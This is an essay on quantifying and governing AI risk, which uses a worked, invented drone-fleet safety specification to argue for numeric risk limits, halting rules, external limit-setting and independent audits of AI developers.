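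People can agree that a risk is "unlikely" while having different probabilities in mind, and stating numbers would reveal the disagreement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". (Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.) Four supporting claims, based on different evidence, describe it as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Four weak reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent, but readers can't check whether they do without numerical probabilities.

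According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the same report raised the company's estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The estimated risk rose tenfold if these terms mean 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, but only 25% if they mean 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 800.

### Where the comparison with weapons fails

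The law of war permits some harm to civilians in return for military advantage, which a civilian product does not offer. But societies also accept deaths from useful civilian technology, including cars. Similarly, Anthropic's policy requires each risk report to explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks.

That reply is only partly convincing, because commanders and civilian operators have different alternatives. A commander may have no other way to stop an attack on a town. But a van can deliver a parcel if a drone doesn't, so the drone's benefit is only its improvement over the van. Whoever approves a civilian system should therefore compare it with the safest practical alternative.

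The US military makes a similar distinction between combat and training. Because the 2015 collateral damage estimation method allows too much risk for live-fire training, the Joint Chiefs of Staff left training to each service's range regulations and peacetime rules. A crew could therefore drop the same bomb under a looser risk limit in combat than in training, because in combat the country needs the target destroyed.

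Most AI releases are more like a military exercise than a battle, because the developer can usually wait, add safeguards or try somewhere else. Peacetime range safety is therefore the better model. It sets separate limits on expected casualties and on the risk to any one person. These limits also apply to rockets that fly over the public, so the model can fit AI products even though they are used among the public rather than on a closed range. However, waiting can also lead to deaths. If a hospital's dosing program would prevent more overdoses than it causes, a strict limit could keep a dangerous practice in place. Comparing the program with the pharmacists it assists would show whether this is the case.

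Language models pose another difficulty, because no physical law describes their errors. Bomb fragments slow down in the air in much the same way every time, whereas the harm from a chatbot's answer depends on who asked and what they do next. But the military's most important error, attacking the wrong target, has no physical model either, and a force could estimate how often it happens by checking a sample of cases. Sampling works equally well for a chatbot's common mistakes, but it can't estimate the likelihood of disasters that have never happened.

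Damage estimation also treats harm to civilians as an accident. Some of the worst harm from a language model could come from users who are trying to cause it, and past error rates are a poor guide to how much harm they will manage to do. Capability thresholds make more sense for deliberate misuse, since a determined user will look for the most dangerous thing the model can do.

### A specification for a drone fleet

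Delivery drones are an intermediate case, because physics determines how they fall but software controls where they fly. Suppose a company wants to make 1 million delivery flights a year in a city of 1 million people. All the figures below are invented.

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Harms counted | Any death or overnight hospital stay among people outside the company, if a flight contributed to it. Staff injuries and property damage have separate limits |
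| Limit on the average | One serious injury per 10 million flights, or 0.1 a year |
| Limit for any one person | A one-in-a-million chance of serious injury per year |
| Limit on large events | A 1-in-1,000 chance per year of an event that seriously injures 10 or more people |
| Conditions covered | Wind below 12 metres per second, no ice, visibility above 2 kilometres, a working satellite signal, and no crowds below. New drones, heavier parcels or major software changes need a new approval |
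| Test evidence | Flight and parachute tests that support the limits on each part with 95 percent confidence, and a published argument that connects them to the limit on injuries |
| Exceptions | The aviation authority may approve up to 100 urgent medical flights a year outside these conditions. Nobody may approve a flight over a crowd |
| Audit | An auditor whom the authority selects checks every fall and 3,000 other flights a year, chosen at random |
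| Halt | One serious injury, or six falls in a calendar month, grounds the fleet |

The definition of harm includes injuries to a cyclist who swerves to avoid a low-flying drone, because an injury that nobody counts would not affect the limit. A "fall" means that the drone's recorder shows its motors stopping or its parachute opening in flight. Without this definition, the company could relabel falls as emergency landings.

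The limit on the average could come from a comparison with vans. If vans seriously injure one person per 4 million deliveries, drones at the limit would cause less than half as many injuries. Requiring a clear improvement is reasonable because people below the route are exposed to the risk whether or not they order anything.

That average would still allow the company to concentrate the danger on a few streets. Spread over the whole city, 0.1 injuries a year is a risk of one in 10 million per resident. If 50 people live beside the depot and half the risk falls on them, each has a one-in-1,000 chance of serious injury every year. The limit for any one person prevents this by capping each neighbour's risk at ten times the average. To meet that limit, the company would have to vary its routes or move the depot.

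Exceptions also count towards the total. If a flight in high wind is 50 times as risky as an ordinary one, 100 such flights use as much of the yearly allowance as 5,000 ordinary flights. The authority should record the reason for each exception, since a long list of similar reasons would suggest that the normal conditions are wrong.

### Thirty years of flights

To show with 95 percent confidence that it meets the limit, the company would need roughly 3 ÷ p flights without a serious injury, where p is the highest probability of serious injury allowed per flight. That comes to 30 million flights, which would take 30 years at full scale. The company therefore has to divide the limit among the possible causes of injury and test each cause separately.

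| Cause | Serious injuries allowed per 10 million flights |
|---|---|
| A drone falls and its parachute fails | 0.2 |
| A drone falls under its parachute | 0.2 |
| Propellers or a parcel hit somebody at the doorstep | 0.3 |
| A drone startles a driver or cyclist | 0.1 |
| Causes that nobody has thought of | 0.2 |
| Total | 1.0 |

The allowance for failed parachutes comes from three rates. If one flight in 50,000 ends in a fall, 10 million flights produce 200 falls. Parachutes fail in one fall in 50, so four drones fall without a working parachute. If a falling drone hits a person one time in 20, and every hit without a parachute is serious, those four drones cause 0.2 serious injuries. The other 196 drones come down under parachutes and hit about ten people. If one in 50 of those hits is serious, they add another 0.2.

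The company could test these smaller figures. It could support the first with 150,000 flights over empty farmland without a fall, which would take 300 days at 500 flights a day, and the second with 149 parachute openings in a row. To be 95 percent confident in both, it would need about 184,000 flights and 183 openings. It would have to estimate the chance of hitting somebody from population maps and simulated falls, and the chance of serious injury under a parachute from experiments with crash-test dummies. Both estimates are less certain than a count of real flights.

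The calculation also assumes that the fault that makes a drone fall does not disable its parachute. Suppose that one fall in five starts with a battery fault that also disables the parachute. Parachutes would then fail in about 22 percent of falls, and these failures alone would cause 2.2 serious injuries per 10 million flights, more than twice the limit for the whole fleet. Testers would miss this problem if they only opened parachutes on working drones. They need to cut the power in flight, and the parachute needs its own battery.

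The parachute's trigger also has to be separate from the flight software, because one bad update could affect every drone at once. With 20-minute flights spread over a 14-hour day, about 65 drones are in the air at any moment. If an update made all of them fall, the company could expect about 0.07 serious injuries with working parachutes and more than three if the update disabled the parachutes too. No practical test can confirm that the drones meet the limit on large events, so the company has to rely on precautions such as avoiding crowds and airports, and installing each update on ten drones before the rest.

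Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) give a method for setting out such an argument, in templates they wrote for Dstl, the British defence laboratory. An engineer states a claim, the evidence for it, and the reasoning that connects the two. Reviewers then add "defeaters", or reasons to doubt the claim. If a parachute failed to open in the rain, that would be evidence that the claim is false (a "rebutting" defeater). If all 149 tests turned out to have taken place in still air, the claim might still be true but would be poorly supported (an "undercutting" defeater). The engineer has to answer each defeater or weaken the claim. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, also relies on structured arguments, so a maker of driverless cars can justify a release without first test-driving its cars for hundreds of millions of hours.

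The company would start over farmland, move on to industrial estates and thinly populated suburbs, and only then serve the whole city. A first full year without a serious injury would only support an upper bound of three injuries per million flights, which is 30 times the allowed rate. The number of falls gives useful evidence much sooner. If eight drones fall in that year, the company can be 95 percent confident that the rate of falls is below about 14 per million flights, which is within the budget of 20.

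The audit is needed because the company reports its own falls. Even if the auditor finds no unreported falls in the random sample of 3,000 flights, one flight in 1,000 could still have an unreported fall, which would mean 1,000 a year. The sample can reveal widespread failures to report falls, but not infrequent ones. The auditor should therefore also compare the reported falls with the number of parachutes the company repacks, and the reported injuries with hospital records.

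### Deciding in advance when to stop

Serious injuries are too rare to be the only reason for grounding the fleet. A fleet five times as dangerous as the limit allows would operate for an average of two years before its first serious injury. A single injury is also weak evidence that the fleet exceeds the limit, because a fleet exactly at the limit has about a 10 percent chance of at least one in a year. One injury should still ground the drones while investigators look for the cause, which may be easy to fix and could injure somebody else the next day.

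Falls give a faster warning. At the permitted rate of 20 a year, six or more falls would occur in under 1 percent of months. If a bad batch of motors raised the rate fivefold, the chance of six or more in the first month would be 84 percent. The authority should allow flights to resume only after the company has found and fixed the cause.

It matters to write the rule for when to stop using the system beforehand, because stopping is expensive and the people who decide are usually under pressure to continue. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) proposes such a rule for military targeting. Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would suspend the AI system in comparable missions and lead to an independent review and a public explanation. Hudson compares this with a practice in software engineering, where a team that exceeds its agreed level of failures stops releasing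 new features until it has fixed the problem.

Hudson reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, so commanders would probably object that a suspension could cripple a campaign. They might also respond to one by planning the same strikes by hand, in a hurry, with no benefit to civilians, so a suspension would need to slow the strikes as well as switch off the software. The rule would need a definition of "grave", and evidence from outside the military should be enough to trigger a suspension. Otherwise a force that looked less carefully for harm would face fewer suspensions.

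AI companies have stopped work voluntarily. *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (Kanchwala) reports that OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 after a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and concerns about Astra's abilities. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security measures could keep up. These pauses may well have reduced risk, but neither followed from a published number, so outsiders could not have demanded them and have no clear test for when they should end.

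The EU code goes further by requiring developers that sign it to take measures such as restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model if a risk becomes unacceptable or foreseeably soon will. Before release, they must also list the foreseeable conditions under which their case for the model's safety would no longer hold. The list could include precise halting rules, though the code doesn't require numbers.

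Nobody can reliably recall a model once people have downloaded copies. A developer that plans to let people download its model should therefore meet a stricter limit, as a rocket operator must if it has no way to abort the flight.

### Filling in the form for a general-purpose model

| Item | Can the developer of a general-purpose model fill it in? |
|---|---|
| Harms counted | Yes, for a list of named harms |
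| Limit on the average | Yes for common failures, such as dangerous advice about medicines, but not for catastrophes |
| Limit on large events | Only with expert judgement, supported by limits on capability |
| Conditions covered | Partly. The developer can specify versions, tools and types of user, but not everything people will ask |
| Test evidence | Partly. Tests can measure abilities and the strength of safeguards |
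| Exceptions, audit and halt | Yes |

The last row does not require an error distribution. A developer can name the person who approves an exception, give an auditor a random sample of records and commit to a halting rule today. The EU code already requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. These help outsiders interpret the results, but five samples are far too few to estimate an error rate.

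A capability limit can also be a number, which is more exact than a description. Suppose a developer decides that its model must not raise people's success rate on a dangerous laboratory task by more than 8 percentage points. It tests this by giving a harmless substitute for the task to 200 volunteers with basic science training, half of whom have help from the model. Five of the 100 without the model succeed, compared with nine of the 100 with it, an improvement of 4 points. With groups this small, the true improvement could be as high as 10 points, so the developer can't rule out that the model exceeds the limit.

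In August, OpenAI treated the same kind of uncertainty about Astra as a reason for caution. Waiting for proof that a model is dangerous would reward a developer for running small, uninformative tests. A "cannot rule out" rule gives the developer a reason to run better tests. With 1,000 volunteers in each group and the same success rates, the upper end would fall to about 6 points and the model would pass.

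The model should pass with a safety margin, because users may find better ways of using it than the testers did. The EU code requires a margin for this reason. The margin must also account for possible safeguard failures and for how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. The requirement to consider past accuracy is the closest these frameworks come to checking casualty estimates against results, though developers can meet it only if they keep their old predictions.

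People have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose five experts separately estimate the chance that misuse of the model will contribute to an attack that kills more than 100 people within a year. They answer 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50. The median is 1 in 1,000, but the average is about 1 in 230 because the 1 in 50 estimate raises it so much. If the limit is 1 in 500, the model passes when the median is used and fails when the average is used.

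Whoever runs the exercise should choose the rule for combining the experts' answers before seeing them. The average is safer if the pessimist may know something the others don't, but it also lets one careless answer block a release. The experts should read each other's reasons and answer again, and the developer should publish the full range. These numbers would still be opinions, but unlike a rating of "low", they let readers see the disagreement and, over many forecasts of smaller incidents, learn which experts to trust.

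A structured argument can bring the tests and opinions together. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues. Ideally, this would be a "safety case", a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk. OpenAI treats that as an aspiration, because AI systems become more complex in unexpected ways at each new level of ability and it will be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. For a general-purpose model, the list of unanswered doubts may be the most informative part of the document.

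### Who should set the limit

At present, developers mostly set their own limits. Even under the EU code, each company defines and justifies its own risk tiers, then sends the unredacted framework to the EU's AI Office within five business days of confirming it. The Office can question a lenient limit, but its review starts from the developer's text.

A developer can also change its limit when the limit becomes inconvenient. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its framework after Astra approached the Critical threshold. The company may have had good reasons, and its new monitoring, which adds about 20 percent to computing costs, suggests that it took the danger seriously. But people outside the company can't tell whether the new rules are an improvement or a way to avoid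 the old ones until they see the text.

Anthropic changed its policy more fundamentally in February 2026. It had committed to keeping its models' risks at acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the industry. It argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace of development. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises that many people had based important decisions on. The research organisation GovAI, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, thinks on balance that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow in practice.

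Both can be right, and together they make a strong case for having someone other than the company set the limit. If competition makes a company's own promise too hard to keep, a limit that also binds all its competitors removes much of that pressure. Anthropic thinks third parties should probably decide which developers must justify their systems' safety and whether the justification is adequate. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for legislation that includes risk assessment, testing and auditing.

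A public authority could base its figures on existing limits for other dangers, such as the British ones that Goldman and Tsotsos cite. A reactor accident capable of killing over 100 people should have less than a one-in-10-million chance of happening in any year. For workers in large industrial plants, the highest tolerable risk of death is one in 1,000 per year, and the target is one in a million.

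A pair of figures like the last one would also suit AI. The authority would refuse approval if the risk were above the higher figure. If the risk were between the two, it would approve the system only if the developer had made every reasonable reduction, so that the limit doesn't become permission to cause that much harm. Nobody could demonstrate that a general-purpose model meets a figure of one in 10 million for catastrophic risks, but the figure would still show how far the available evidence is from what society demands of a reactor.

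The authority should also control changes. Anthropic's board approves changes to its policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic publishes the new version on or before the day it takes effect. For the drone fleet, the company could tighten a limit at once but would need the authority's consent and 60 days' public notice to relax one.

### Who should check it

Outside review has already been useful. In February 2026, Anthropic claimed that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined this claim in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, with access to non-public material. METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the claim, but it did not find that the risk was high.

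Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the company has removed important information from the public version. The trust can request a review at other times. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the company does not restrict what they publish, except for confidential information. But they receive the report up to a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment, so a review could arrive after the chief executive and another officer have made the deployment decision it was meant to inform.

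Outside checks will soon become more common. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The agreement follows the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Amodei writes that the accord also called for steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's.

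In the expert survey *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), 62 to 87 percent of respondents, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent audits before release would effectively reduce the risk. Almost all thought such audits were technically feasible. The respondents were judging a practice that hardly existed at the time, and its effect will depend on what the auditors examine.

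An auditor can check whether a company followed its own procedure, or whether its models are safe enough. Anthropic commissions a review roughly once a year that covers only procedure. A company could pass such an audit even if its risk limit were far too lenient. Under the agreement with the White House, minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. Until then, auditors may have little to measure a company against except its own rules.

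An auditor that depends on the company for its next contract also has a reason to be lenient. For the drone fleet, the company pays for the audit but the aviation authority selects the auditor, and the same arrangement would work for AI. The auditor should choose the random sample itself, see the failures as well as the summary, and be able to tell the authority directly that a halting rule has been triggered. If it can report only to the company's managers, they will decide whether anyone else hears about it, even though they would lose money from a halt.
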